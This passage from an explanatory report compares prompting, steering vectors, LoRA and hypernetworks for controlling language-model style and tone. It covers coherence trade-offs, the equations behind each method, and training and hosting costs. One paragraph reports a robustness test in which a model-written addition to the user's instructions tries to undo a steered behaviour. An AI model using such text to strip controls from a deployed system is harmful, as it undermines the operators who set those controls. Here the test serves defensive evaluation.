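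A vector can also change the direction in which a prompt shifts a model's answers. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) tried to match models' answers to the values that people in different countries report in surveys. In all three models tested, a prompt and a vector together came closer to the survey results on average than either did alone. In Gemma, the prompt mostly strengthened the vector's effect. In Qwen, the combination changed both the direction and size of the shift, while in Llama it changed the direction but the answers moved little. Developers therefore can't predict the combined effect by adding up the separate effects and have to test the prompt and vector together.

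Hybrids don't always help. In Sprejer and colleagues' test of Auto Steer, adding a prompt weakened the requested style on the 70B Llama model.

### Larger and newer models

Most of these comparisons use models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, released in 2024 or earlier. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable, and outside researchers generally can't access their activations to run the same tests.

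*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) includes a somewhat larger model, Gemma-2-27B, which had to explain things through good analogies. The overall score, again a harmonic mean, was 4.62 with a prompt that asked for analogies, 3.98 with a vector for analogies and 3.18 with no control. With the vector, fluency and relevance both rose from about 4.1 to about 4.5, perhaps because an analogy improves many explanations. At higher steering strengths, the overall score collapsed.

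The AxBench results suggest that prompting gains more from a larger model than steering does. A-PSR's lead over prompting shrank from 0.140 on the 2B model to 0.045 on the 9B, and FLAS's lead shrank even more. If this continued, prompting would outscore steering on AxBench with larger models. But two sizes from one model family aren't enough to establish a trend, and AxBench's concepts may favour prompting.

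In a newer comparison, *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed the model instead of the steering method. They trained Mancelle-3B, a model with 3 billion weights and a separate control input. Throughout the first stage of training, this input indicated which groups of SAE features would be active in the next stretch of text, so the model learned to rely on it. The main part of the model can read the control input but can't alter it. Another component turns a one-sentence description of a concept into settings for 844 such groups.

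In AxBench scores across 100 concepts, Mancelle-3B expressed the concept about as clearly as Qwen2.5-3B and SmolLM3-3B did with prompts, but its replies were less relevant and fluent. This may be due to its limited training rather than its control input. Mancelle-3B trained on less than 5% as many tokens, and it answered only 35% of general knowledge questions correctly, compared with 57% for Qwen.

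Mancelle-3B's advantage appeared when someone tried to undo the control. For each concept, Castillo and colleagues had a language model write up to eight additions to the user's instruction, keeping those that made the concept less visible. With prompting, Qwen kept 26% of its concept score and SmolLM3 kept 19%. Mancelle-3B kept 88% when the concept was set by a sentence and 92% when it was set by examples.

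Training can also partly protect an ordinary prompt. Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an older open model, to follow steering prompts, and it kept 85% of its concept score under the same attack. When the attacker could optimise the input vectors directly, Pythia lost more than half of its concept score, while Mancelle-3B kept at least 81%. An attacker who could write into Mancelle-3B's internal layers still removed most of the control. For a bank whose customers can only type messages, though, resistance to hostile text may matter more than a small difference in fluency. AxBench, SteerEval and SteerScope don't test whether a user's messages can stop the target behaviour.

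## Why stronger control damages coherence, and whether it must

In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, the steering methods that expressed a concept more clearly than a prompt also did more damage to the rest of the reply. Strong control may inevitably reduce coherence, in which case the bank has to choose between a very warm assistant and a coherent one. But if the damage occurs because present methods apply control badly, a better method could make the assistant both.

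### One equation for three methods

Steering vectors aren't the only form of control that fails at high strength. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, compared them with LoRA and with local fine-tuning, which retrains the weights in just one part of the network. All three methods change a step that occurs throughout a language model, in which a layer multiplies an input vector h by a matrix W and adds a fixed vector b, called the bias. With control added, this becomes

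output = (W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb)

where ΔW and Δb are the changes and m₁ and m₂ are their strengths. Compared with the original output, Wh + b, the layer has gained

m₁ΔWh + m₂Δb

Local fine-tuning changes both the layer's weights, by ΔW, and its bias, by Δb. LoRA changes only the weights, with ΔW = BA, and steering with a vector v changes only the bias, with Δb = v. Each method therefore adds a vector to the layer's output, but only steering adds the same vector for every input.

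The equation describes a single step, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes many layers whose effects interact. But researchers can use it to apply all three methods at one place in a model and increase the strength of each. Xu and colleagues did this at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and layer 14 of Qwen-2.5-7B, using questions about personality and power-seeking, and ten AxBench concepts.

### Preference and utility

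When a steered model fails to write a positive review, it may not be positive enough, or it may be writing nonsense. To separate the two, Xu and colleagues pair each question with two matched answers, one that shows the target behaviour and one that shows its opposite. If the model gives the wanted answer probability w and the unwanted answer probability u, then

preference log-odds = log( w / u )

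utility log-odds = log( (w + u) / (1 − w − u) )

Preference measures which of the two answers the model favours. Utility measures how likely the model is to write either answer rather than something else. Xu and colleagues treat this likelihood as the model's ability to do the task. The table gives an invented example.

| | Wanted answer | Unwanted answer | Anything else | Preference | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
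| No control | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.10 | −0.41 |
| Strong control | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.95 | 2.20 | −2.94 |

Strong control raises the odds of the wanted answer over the alternative from 3:1 to 9:1, but it lowers the probability that the model writes that answer from 30% to 4.5%.

The weakness of this measure is that "anything else" includes good answers, so a model that writes an equally good review in different words loses utility. It works best when the two answers cover every valid reply, as with a yes-or-no question. For open-ended writing, a fall in utility shows that the model has moved away from two particular texts, which is only indirect evidence of incoherence.

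With all three methods, preference rose roughly linearly at low strengths, then flattened. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell as the strength grew in either direction, before levelling off. In some cases a very low strength raised it slightly. Increasing the strength of a LoRA should therefore cause much the same kind of damage as increasing the strength of a steering vector.

### The region that later layers can read

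Xu and colleagues explain these curves by the limited range of activations that the later layers receive during training. The earlier layers produce activations in only a small region, which the paper calls the activation manifold, of the space of possible activations. A small push leaves an activation in or near this region, but a large one moves it to where the later layers never learned to process it, so they produce unreliable output.

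The paper expresses this with a validity factor D, which is 1 inside the region and falls towards 0 outside it:

D(m) = ( 1 + (m − m₀)² / L )^(−p)

Here m is the strength, m₀ is the strength at which the activation is closest to the region, L sets how far it can move before validity drops, and p sets how steep the drop is. The two log-odds are then

preference = (a·m + c) · D(m) + d

utility = e · D(m) + f

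where a, c, d, e and f are constants. Take m₀ = 0, L = 4, p = ½ and a = 1, with c and d at zero. At strengths 1, 2, 4 and 8, preference is 0.89, 1.41, 1.79 and 1.94, while validity is 0.89, 0.71, 0.45 and 0.24. The last doubling of strength adds only 0.15 to preference and nearly halves validity.

Xu and colleagues assume that the region exists, that validity falls with distance from it, and that this fall causes most of the damage. They also assume that the steering direction has almost no direct effect on utility. They fitted the constants to the measured curves, and the fits explain more than 95% of the variation in most cases, but they didn't measure how far any activation was from the region.

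A close fit is weak support for the explanation because the formula has separate values of m₀, L and p for positive and negative strengths, which gives each preference curve nine adjustable constants. Xu and colleagues also ran a harder test, fitting the curves on one set of questions and predicting results on another. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average and negative for anything worse. For steering vectors, R² was at least 0.96 in 17 of 18 utility tests, and between 0.65 and 0.80 for preference on the AxBench concepts. For local weight changes on those concepts, it was negative in all four preference tests, and as low as −12. The formula therefore predicts the damage from steering vectors well, but it isn't yet a general law for all three methods.

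Some damage may have other causes. A vector extracted from rambling examples would push a model towards rambling even if every activation stayed in the usual region. Hewitt's evidence that one direction can have different effects at different strengths suggests that a strong push may sometimes produce a different behaviour, not just a broken version of what a weaker push produces.

### What breaks in free text

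Log-odds for prepared answers don't show what a damaged reply looks like. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered 13 models, ranging from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, as the models summarised chats, news articles and scientific papers. They used difference-of-means vectors for topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability. As steering strength increased, the models first invented facts that suited the steered trait, then repeated words associated with it.

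A news article reported that the airline Finnair denied flying over Ukraine, then had to admit it after criticism on social media. When steered towards positive sentiment at strength 1.5, a small Llama model wrote that Finnair "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers". The sentence is fluent, so a fluency score would not reveal that the model had turned criticism into praise.

The researchers checked 25 news summaries by hand at each setting to see how common this was. For Llama-3.2-1B, they counted 4 contradictions of the source without steering, 9 when steering towards positive sentiment and 10 when steering towards negative. For the 8B model, the counts were 1, 4 and 3. Steering for readability caused fewer contradictions, 5 and 7 in the 1B model. These samples are small, but the difference makes sense because a model can simplify a sad story without changing what happened,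 whereas making it cheerful may require new facts.

The next table gives GPT-5-mini's ratings of 250 summaries under readability steering. Positive strengths push towards simpler language, and ratings range from 0 to 1.

| Strength | Simplicity | Faithfulness to source | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| −1 | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
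| 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

At a strength of 0.5, the summaries are already as simple as they will get, with almost no damage. Steering beyond that does a great deal of damage without making them any simpler. In the other direction, a strength of −1 makes the language far more complex and lowers fluency by just 0.04.

*Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models* (Wolf et al., 2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect such a range. In its bounds, the benefit of steering grows in proportion to the size of the push, while the harm to the model's general helpfulness grows with the square of that size. Suppose a push of strength 1 gains 10 points of the target behaviour and loses 2 points of helpfulness. A push of 0.5 then gains 5 and loses only 0.5, while a push of 5 gains 50 and loses 50. In Braun and colleagues' table,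 the damage grows even faster, with a fluency loss of 0.05 at strength 1 and 0.53 at strength 2, where a square law would give 0.20. This isn't a direct test, because the theory concerns helpfulness and not fluency, but a developer shouldn't rely on a square law to predict where text will break down.

Adding a prompt can help keep the steering strength within the safe range. Gemma 3 12B needed a strength of about 1.5 to shift the sentiment of its summaries by 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. When the prompt also asked for that sentiment, a strength of 0.5 was enough. Braun and colleagues conclude that combining a prompt with moderate steering gives the best balance of control and quality. At high strengths, though, the combination could damage the summaries more than steering alone. Prompting alone barely harmed the summaries but gave weaker control in small models. The prompts only added a short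 phrase such as "using simple and easy to understand language", so better prompts might have worked better.

### When control works, and what counts as fluent

*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) reports similar damage from steering models towards 60 concepts, such as carrots and socks. The study covered four models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. In the base models, whenever a steering method successfully introduced a concept, fluency and adherence to the instruction fell sharply. One steered model repeatedly wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". Prompting and LoRA fine-tuning introduced the concepts more successfully and kept the text more fluent.

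In the instruction-tuned models, steering hardly introduced the concepts at all, and the text stayed fluent because steering barely changed it. Other vectors work better on instruction-tuned models, which matters to developers because deployed chatbots are instruction-tuned. On the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, Xu and colleagues raised the AxBench concept score from 0.48 to 1.16 out of 2 with a difference of means, and to 1.70 or more with trained vectors. Macocco and colleagues extracted their vectors from standalone sentences rather than replies to users, which may partly explain why those vectors had so little effect.

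The ranking reversed when the task was to remove a behaviour. On prompts designed to provoke toxic language, all the steering methods reduced toxicity more than prompting or fine-tuning did. Toxicity was the only removal task in the study, so this may not apply to other behaviours. But it does mean that we can't use results on adding a concept to decide which method is best at suppressing one.

The study also casts doubt on perplexity, the usual measure of fluency in steering research. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and researchers generally treat low values as a sign of fluency. Across 48 combinations of model and method, perplexity had zero correlation with a language model's fluency ratings. Repeated text is easy to predict, so the carrot sentence can score well. Original writing, such as a fine-tuned model's description of a sound "like the whisper of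 a sock sliding across a drawer", can score badly.

A much simpler measure, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, correlated at 0.81 with the fluency ratings. The carrot sentence has 10 words, 6 of them different, so it scores 0.6. Repeating the sentence halves the score to 0.3, because it adds words but no new ones. This measure detects repetition, the most common failure in the study, but it would miss a fluent false claim like the one about Finnair.

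### Keeping activations in their usual range

If coherence suffers because activations leave the region that later layers can read, a program could stop each push before that happens. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, set the strength separately for every token and layer. They first record activations from prompts on which the model already shows the target behaviour. Then, for each new activation h, they choose

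the largest α for which distance(h + α·v) ≤ ε

The distance is measured from the centre of the recorded activations, in units of how much they vary in each direction. The limit ε is the distance within which 95% of the recorded activations fall.

In one dimension, suppose the recorded activations centre on 4 and the limit allows values from 2 to 6. With v = 1, an activation at 1 gets a push of 5 to reach 6, and one at 5 gets a push of 1. A fixed strength of 3 would move the first to 4, the centre, but the second to 8, outside the limit. If no strength brings an activation within the limit, the method uses the one that brings it closest.

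Vogels and colleagues first compress the activations to a few directions that account for 40% of their variation, because distances are unreliable in thousands of dimensions. They steer only at layers where the vector separates the two kinds of example well.

The next table averages their results over six small instruction-tuned models and three open-ended tasks. A control score of 0.5 means steering corrected half of the replies that lacked the target behaviour, and the score is negative if steering spoils good replies. MERA is another method that adapts the steering strength to each activation, but it doesn't check whether the result stays in the usual range.

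| Method | Control | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed strength 1 | 0.32 | 4.29 |
| Fixed strength 1.5 | 0.27 | 4.57 |
| In-Distribution Steering | 0.55 | 4.75 |
| MERA | 0.18 | 7.66 |

In-Distribution Steering gives much more control than either fixed strength. Raising the fixed strength from 1 to 1.5 made control worse, so the gain comes from adapting the strength. MERA's output sometimes collapsed into repeated fragments, which the range limit seems to prevent.

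Perplexity still rose, however, although given Macocco and colleagues' results it is a poor measure of whether the text was coherent. The gain also varied by task. On refusal, a fixed strength of 1 matched or beat the new method on three of the six models, with lower perplexity each time. A limit that tracks only 40% of the variation can't guarantee that an activation is normal in other respects. The method also pushes each activation as far as the limit allows, so it is designed to maximise control within the range rather than minimise disturbance.

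Braun and colleagues tried steering more selectively, skipping any token whose activation already lies further along the steering direction than the average positive example. This reduced the damage but also weakened the control.

### Steering only the first tokens

Most steering methods change the model's activations at every token of a reply, so the disturbances can accumulate. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) describes a method called Prefix Steering, which changes activations only at the last token of the prompt, or at that token and the next four.

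Steering a model briefly can have a lasting effect because later tokens attend to the changed activations. This resembles how a prompt works, and Zhu and Zhu prove a limited version of the similarity. Suppose an attention head gives an existing token a raw weight of 2 and a value of 3, and would give an added prompt token a weight of 1 and a value of 9. Together the two tokens would contribute 2×3 + 1×9 = 15, with a total weight of 3. Steering the existing token to a weight of 3 and a value of 5 gives the same contribution and total weight without the added token. Under a technical condition on the head's weights, such a change always exists when the rest of the context is held fixed. The proof covers one attention step, not a whole model generating text freely, and the match becomes harder to maintain as more tokens are steered.

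The generated text also sustains the effect of steering. In one example, a model was asked for instructions to make a dangerous drug and steered at the last prompt token. It began its reply with "Sorry" and continued the refusal without further steering.

Zhu and Zhu tested four models with 1.7 to 32 billion weights. Three tasks required safe, positive or polite replies, and two required the final answer to a mathematics problem to be in a particular format. They used separate examples to choose the steering strengths, taking the strongest control that kept at least 80% of the model's original accuracy on knowledge or mathematics questions. Brief steering often retained much of the control of continuous steering while preserving more accuracy. It also influenced the format of answers that came after long reasoning. Stopping the steering abruptly was competitive with reducing its strength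 gradually or adapting it to the current activation.

The trade-off remained on a smaller scale. On OLMo 3 7B, steering five tokens generally gave more control than steering one but lowered accuracy somewhat, and continuous steering gave the most control in several tests. Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and boxing answers, while steering was stronger on safety and on plain-text answers, which go against the models' habit of boxing them.

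Accuracy on test questions also doesn't measure coherence, because multiple-choice answers can stay correct while free text gets worse. The judge for the safety task accepted any harmless reply, even one that didn't address the request. The published comparison therefore makes a good case for shorter steering, but it doesn't show how coherent the steered replies are.

### Training for utility as well

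In-Distribution Steering and Prefix Steering change how a program applies a vector. Xu and colleagues instead change how they train it. Their method, SPLIT, can also train a LoRA or a local weight change, and uses the loss

L = λ₁L_w + λ₂L_u + γ · max( 0, θ − (L_u − L_w) )

where L_w and L_u are the losses for the wanted and unwanted answers, each equal to minus the log of that answer's probability. The first two terms keep both answers probable, which protects utility. The third penalises the model until its preference for the wanted answer reaches a margin θ. The constants λ₁, λ₂ and γ set the balance.

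If θ is 2 and the other constants are 1 in the example with two answers, the two losses without control are 1.20 and 2.30, and preference is 0.90 short of the margin, so the total is 4.41. Strong control clears the margin but makes the answers so improbable that the total rises to 8.40. Training would therefore discourage this kind of control, even though it produces a stronger preference. The unwanted answer is rewarded too because a model that can no longer write a coherent negative review has probably lost some of its ability to write reviews.

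The table compares SPLIT with RePS, Wu and colleagues' preference-based method. Each cell gives the concept score, then the overall AxBench score, both out of 2.

| Form of control | Gemma, RePS | Gemma, SPLIT | Qwen, RePS | Qwen, SPLIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local weights | 1.78 / 1.64 | 1.85 / 1.62 | 1.69 / 1.42 | 1.70 / 1.43 |
| LoRA | 1.74 / 1.65 | 1.78 / 1.64 | 1.49 / 1.40 | 1.74 / 1.64 |
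| Steering vector | 1.70 / 1.56 | 1.85 / 1.65 | 1.74 / 1.64 | 1.81 / 1.65 |

SPLIT expressed the concept more clearly in all six comparisons, but its overall score was higher in only four. The gains were substantial for the vector on Gemma and the LoRA on Qwen. The other four differences in overall score were 0.02 or less, and the test set had only eight examples for each of the ten concepts. In the two cases where SPLIT scored lower overall, it gained concept strength at the expense of relevance or fluency, which is the trade-off it was meant to improve. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that models using SPLIT may still ignore instructions or drift off topic at extreme strengths.

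### Feedback from layer to layer

Engineers often control a machine by repeatedly measuring and correcting its error, the difference between where the machine is and where it should be. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to steering. It treats a model's layers as successive moments and defines the error at layer k, e(k), as the average activation for target examples minus the average for the examples to be changed. Ordinary steering then corresponds to a proportional controller, whose correction is a fixed multiple of the current error.

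A proportional controller weakens as the error shrinks, so a steady disturbance can leave a permanent gap. A heater that runs only in proportion to how cold a room is will settle slightly below the chosen temperature, because at exactly that temperature it would switch off. The standard solution adds two terms:

correction = K₁ · e(k) + K₂ · (sum of errors so far) + K₃ · (e(k) − e(k−1))

The sum keeps growing while any gap remains, so it eventually closes the gap. The last term responds to how fast the error is changing, which reduces overshooting. If the errors at three layers are 4, 2 and 1, with K₁ = 1 and K₂ = K₃ = 0.5, the correction at the third layer is 1 + 3.5 − 0.5 = 4, compared with 1 for the proportional controller.

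In a pretrained Qwen model with 3 billion weights, the proportional controller left a persistent error. Adding the sum term removed the error but caused overshoot, and using all three terms removed it with less overshoot. The paper calls this method PID Steering and reports better control than existing methods at tasks such as reducing toxicity.

This kind of feedback makes the target easier to reach, but doesn't by itself protect coherence. As the example shows, it can require a larger push. The errors are also averages over training examples, computed while building the vectors. The controller doesn't monitor the reply in progress, so it can't detect when a sentence starts repeating.

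### Whether the trade-off remains

Other methods limit what the push disturbs. Some change only the neurons most closely connected with a concept. COAST, one of the two steering methods in Zhu and Zhu's tests, rotates each activation to a chosen angle from the steering vector, keeping its length the same and disturbing other features as little as possible. Even so, short pushes usually preserved more accuracy than applying COAST throughout the reply. Directions that depend on the context don't guarantee coherence either. FLAS, which uses them, lost more relevance than LoRA in Yang and colleagues' test.

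So far, these remedies shift the trade-off without removing it. In-Distribution Steering and Prefix Steering have the best evidence of a real improvement, because a developer can't match their results just by choosing a different fixed steering strength. But none of these studies shows that a developer can keep increasing control without eventually losing quality.

Much of the remaining damage is probably avoidable. When a model is prompted to write strongly formal prose, its activations produce text that is both formal and coherent. The difficulty is producing such activations by steering. A-PSR, which learns to copy them, matched prompting on two Llama models at equal coherence. That result would be hard to explain if strong steering always reduced coherence.

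Some of the loss, however, comes from the request itself, and no method can remove it. A summary of a disaster can't be both cheerful throughout and faithful to the facts, and an answer about sorting a list can't dwell on carrots without becoming less relevant. A better controller could keep such replies fluent, but the developer would still have to choose between the tone and the facts.

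## What each method costs to set up and to run

A bank that could get a warmer tone from either a prompt or a trained model has to decide whether training is worth paying for. The price of the training run is only part of that decision, because each method can cost money at four points.

| Method | Once, for the method | Each new behaviour | Each request | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | nothing | writing the prompt | extra input tokens | test replies after every rewording |
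| LoRA | nothing | examples and a training run | little or nothing, apart from hosting | test replies after every run |
| Steering vector | nothing, unless it comes from an SAE | examples and a way to extract the vector | one addition per token | test replies at every strength tried |
| Hypernetwork | examples and training for many behaviours | a written description | running a second network | test replies for every description |

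Over the life of a product, these add up to

total = method + behaviours × (set-up + checking) + requests × cost per request

Prompting costs little to set up, but its cost grows as people use the product. LoRA and steering vectors cost more to set up for each behaviour, and a hypernetwork has the highest upfront cost. The cheapest method therefore depends on how many behaviours a developer needs and how often people will use each one.

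### How much each method stores

In each layer of Gemma-2-9B, the perceptron's last matrix turns 14,336 numbers into the 3,584 numbers of the residual stream. Formulas from Xu and colleagues give the amount that each method has to store to change this one step:

- retraining the whole matrix and its bias: 14,336 × 3,584 + 3,584 = about 51.4 million numbers
- rank-8 LoRA: 8 × (14,336 + 3,584) = 143,360 numbers
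- steering vector: 3,584 numbers

At two bytes per number, that is 103 MB, 287 KB and 7 KB. A thousand steering vectors would take up about 7 MB.

### Why a small change still takes a lot of computation

LoRA trains 358 times fewer numbers than full fine-tuning in this example, but it doesn't reduce computation by the same factor. A model with P weights uses about 2P arithmetic operations to process a token, one multiplication and one addition per weight. Full fine-tuning uses about 6P per token.

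Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from an AI company that sells fine-tuning, breaks this down for a matrix with N rows and N columns. Running the matrix forwards takes N² steps, each a multiplication and an addition. Passing the error back to earlier layers takes another N², and so does working out how each weight should change. LoRA avoids only the last of these, because the error still has to pass through the frozen weights to reach the small matrices. With rank R, the totals are

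full fine-tuning: 3N²

LoRA: 2N² + 6NR

For N = 4,096 and R = 8, these come to 50.3 million for full fine-tuning and 33.8 million for LoRA. LoRA trains 0.4% as many parameters as full fine-tuning but needs 67% as much computation.

Training a steering vector by gradient descent at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, takes about 3P operations per token, half as many as full fine-tuning. Training runs the whole model forwards but passes the error back through only the 22 layers above the vector. Computing the vector as a difference of means needs no backward pass, and the forward pass can stop at layer 20, so it takes about P operations per token.

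LoRA reduces memory use much further. During full fine-tuning, the program stores running averages for every weight it trains. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that these averages take more than 560 GB for a model with 70 billion weights, which would fill seven of the 80 GB processors common in data centres. With LoRA, the program stores averages for less than 1% as many numbers. According to Thinking Machines, full fine-tuning usually needs about ten times as many processors as running the model, while LoRA needs only slightly more than running it.

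### How cheap training has become

Thinking Machines compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using ranks from 1 to 512 and searching for the best learning rate (the size of each training step) for each. On small and medium-sized datasets, LoRA reached the same loss as full fine-tuning with the same number of examples, so its savings did not require more training data. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, even rank 1 matched full fine-tuning.

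LoRA matched full fine-tuning only under certain conditions. It did worse when it changed only the attention matrices, and in some settings it performed less well with large batches of examples. It also needed a learning rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning did, so a developer who reuses the same settings could wrongly conclude that LoRA doesn't work.

LoRA fell behind when the dataset held more information than the small matrices could store. A rough calculation suggests that a company's style is well below that limit. Text carries about one bit of information per token for a language model, so a thousand letters of 500 tokens each contain about 500,000 bits. Networks can store about two bits per weight, so the 3 million weights of a rank-1 LoRA for Llama-3.1-8B can store about 6 million bits.

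LoRA and full fine-tuning may have different side effects even when they reach the same loss. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structures, so a developer who switches to LoRA should repeat the tests. LoRA's saving in computation can also be small. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026), a small Qwen model needed 56% more training steps with rank-8 LoRA than with full fine-tuning, so the total computation was only 5% lower. With rank-64 LoRA, it was 15% lower. Each figure comes from a single run.

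Training can take even less computation and memory if it changes only a few numbers. TinyLoRA, which Morris and colleagues introduced in 2026, fixes its matrices in advance and trains a handful of coefficients that the whole network shares. In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) used a program to find these coefficients by trial and error, without calculating gradients, which is possible because there are so few. The program picks values for the coefficients, counts how many mathematics problems the model then solves, and uses a statistical model of the results so far to choose the next values. With one to four coefficients, it matched or beat a standard reinforcement learning method on average, using about 30% of the training computation and no more memory than running the model requires. Mathematics suits this approach because a program can check the answers. To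 make a model warmer this way, a developer would first need a reliable way to score warmth.

A bank that fine-tunes a model on 1,000 example conversations of 500 tokens each, going through them three times, pays for 1.5 million tokens of training. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) lists Qwen3-8B at $0.44 per million tokens from July 2026 on Tinker, the Thinking Machines training service, so the bank would pay 66 cents. In December 2026, Fireworks AI, which rents out open models, charges $14.58 per million tokens for GLM 5.3 and $32.55 for Kimi K3, so the same run costs $22 or $49. In July, Fireworks charged twice its LoRA rate for full fine-tuning, according to the cloud company Spheron.

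### When a trained style pays for itself

Training saves money if it lets the bank leave instructions out of every later request:

break-even requests = cost of fine-tuning / (tokens saved × price per token)

The price per token depends heavily on prompt caching. A token's activations depend only on the text before it, so when thousands of requests begin with the same style guide, the provider can compute the guide's activations once and reuse them. Fireworks AI charges $1.40 per million input tokens for GLM 5.3, or $0.26 if they are cached. A cached 1,000-token guide costs $0.00026 per request instead of $0.0014.

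The cost of preparing example data can change the answer even more. If an employee on $40 an hour spends five minutes choosing and correcting each of the 1,000 conversations, the labour comes to $3,333, about 150 times the training bill. The table gives the break-even point for the style guide and for a longer prompt that contains 16 sample replies of 300 tokens each. These break-even points hold only if the trained model behaves as well as the prompted one and costs the same per token.

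| Text that training replaces | Cost per request | Break-even, training bill only | Break-even, with labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style guide, no caching | $0.00140 | 15,600 requests | 2.4 million |
| Style guide, cached | $0.00026 | 84,100 | 12.9 million |
| Sample replies, no caching | $0.00672 | 3,300 | 500,000 |
| Sample replies, cached | $0.00125 | 17,500 | 2.7 million |

Caching raises the break-even point for training more than fivefold. But training can still pay for itself quickly if the bank needs a long set of samples to define "slightly warmer".

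The bank could avoid most of the labour by having a prompted model write the examples. A thousand 300-token replies from GLM 5.3 cost $1.32 in output tokens. The trained model would learn any side effects of the prompt, so someone would still need to read a sample of the replies.

The discount is larger for some closed models. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8.00 per million input tokens and $0.40 for cached ones. But writing text to the cache for 30 minutes costs $10.00 per million tokens, so a prompt that nobody reuses in that time costs more with caching than without. Caching works only for the unchanged beginning of the input, so developers who repeat their instructions at the end of a long conversation pay full price for the new copy.

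Best-of-N sampling is another way to improve a prompt's precision, but three extra 300-token attempts from GLM 5.3 add about $0.004 to a request, 15 times the cost of the cached style guide.

### Hosting the trained model

The break-even figures depend on sharing a server with other customers. Fireworks AI offers per-token billing for LoRAs on selected base models, according to its *Deploying Trained Models*. For LoRAs on other base models, the customer has to rent GPUs, at $8 an hour, or $192 a day, for an H100.

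If each of the bank's requests has a cached 1,000-token style guide, 500 tokens of conversation and a 300-token reply, it costs about $0.0023 on the shared GLM 5.3 service, so $192 would pay for about 84,000 requests. For a bank with fewer requests than that a day, keeping the prompt would be cheaper, even if training were free and the model fitted on one processor. If the model needs eight processors, the threshold rises to about 670,000 requests a day.

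A company that has trained many styles as LoRAs can save money by running them on one copy of the base model. Fireworks AI's *Cost structure* gives a limit of 100 LoRAs per copy. If a single processor could handle the traffic, the shared deployment would cost $8 an hour, compared with $800 for 100 separate deployments. The first token often arrives 10% to 30% later than from the base model, and the server handles fewer requests at busy times. A company with only one LoRA can merge it into the weights and avoid the delay.

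Sharing a base model on Fireworks AI also requires its weights at 16 bits each. Many models run by default at 8 or 4 bits, so the shared copy takes at least twice the memory. If a customer chooses a hardware configuration that Fireworks hasn't validated for that exact model version, the system ignores the choice without reporting an error, and the customer may get the base model's behaviour.

Steering vectors are easier to host in principle. Adding one to Gemma-2-9B takes 3,584 additions per token, compared with about 18 billion operations for the model itself. However, it is hard to find a service that lets customers add them.

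### Finding a strength and starting again

A steering vector may take seconds to extract but much longer to tune. Yang and colleagues tried most steering methods at 14 strengths, but prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning at only one. The useful range of strengths also differs between methods. Their candidate strengths ran from 0.2 to 5 for difference of means, from 2 to 50 for RePS and from 10 to 1,100 for a method called StepODESteer on the smaller Gemma model. For the larger Gemma model, the StepODESteer range ended at 725.

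Testing 14 steering strengths on 50 prompts produces 700 replies. At 300 tokens each, generating them with GLM 5.3 would cost 46 cents at Fireworks AI's half-price rate for spare capacity. Reading them at one a minute takes nearly 12 hours, compared with 50 minutes for a prompt or LoRA tested once. A language model can do most of the judging, but a person has to check its judgments.

Developers have to repeat some of this work whenever the base model changes. A LoRA or steering vector works only with the exact model it was made for. The bank could reuse its examples, so it would pay for a second training run and a second round of tests but not for another $3,333 of labour. A prompt can be reused unchanged, but the new model may respond to it differently. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both models before they switch.

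OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 and every fine-tuned version of it on 14 January 2027, 21 months after the date in the model's name. At GLM 5.3 prices, a bank that fine-tuned a model to replace a cached 1,000-token guide would need about 20,000 requests a day to recover the cost of training and labour within 21 months.

Those customers can't simply retrain on the replacement. OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and will stop existing customers from starting new training runs on 6 January 2027. The software company Tessl links the decision to stronger models, which reduce the need for fine-tuning. Customers who want one of OpenAI's latest models now mostly have to rely on prompting. They could fine-tune an open model instead, but they would have to accept any loss in quality.

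### What HyperSteer saves

A hypernetwork spreads its training over many behaviours. Sun and colleagues measured how much computation HyperSteer saves in this way on Gemma-2-2B. Training one ReFT-r1 vector took about 666 trillion operations. They then trained HyperSteer on sets of between 10 and 16,000 behaviours, stopping each time when its loss on ten of the training behaviours matched that of ReFT-r1, and divided the computation by the number of behaviours c. A simple curve fits the results closely:

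trillions of operations per behaviour = 87.7 + 1,521 · e^(−0.0034c)

| Behaviours in the training set | HyperSteer, per behaviour | ReFT-r1, per behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,558 | 666 |
| 100 | 1,170 | 666 |
| 1,000 | 138 | 666 |
| 16,000 | 88 | 666 |

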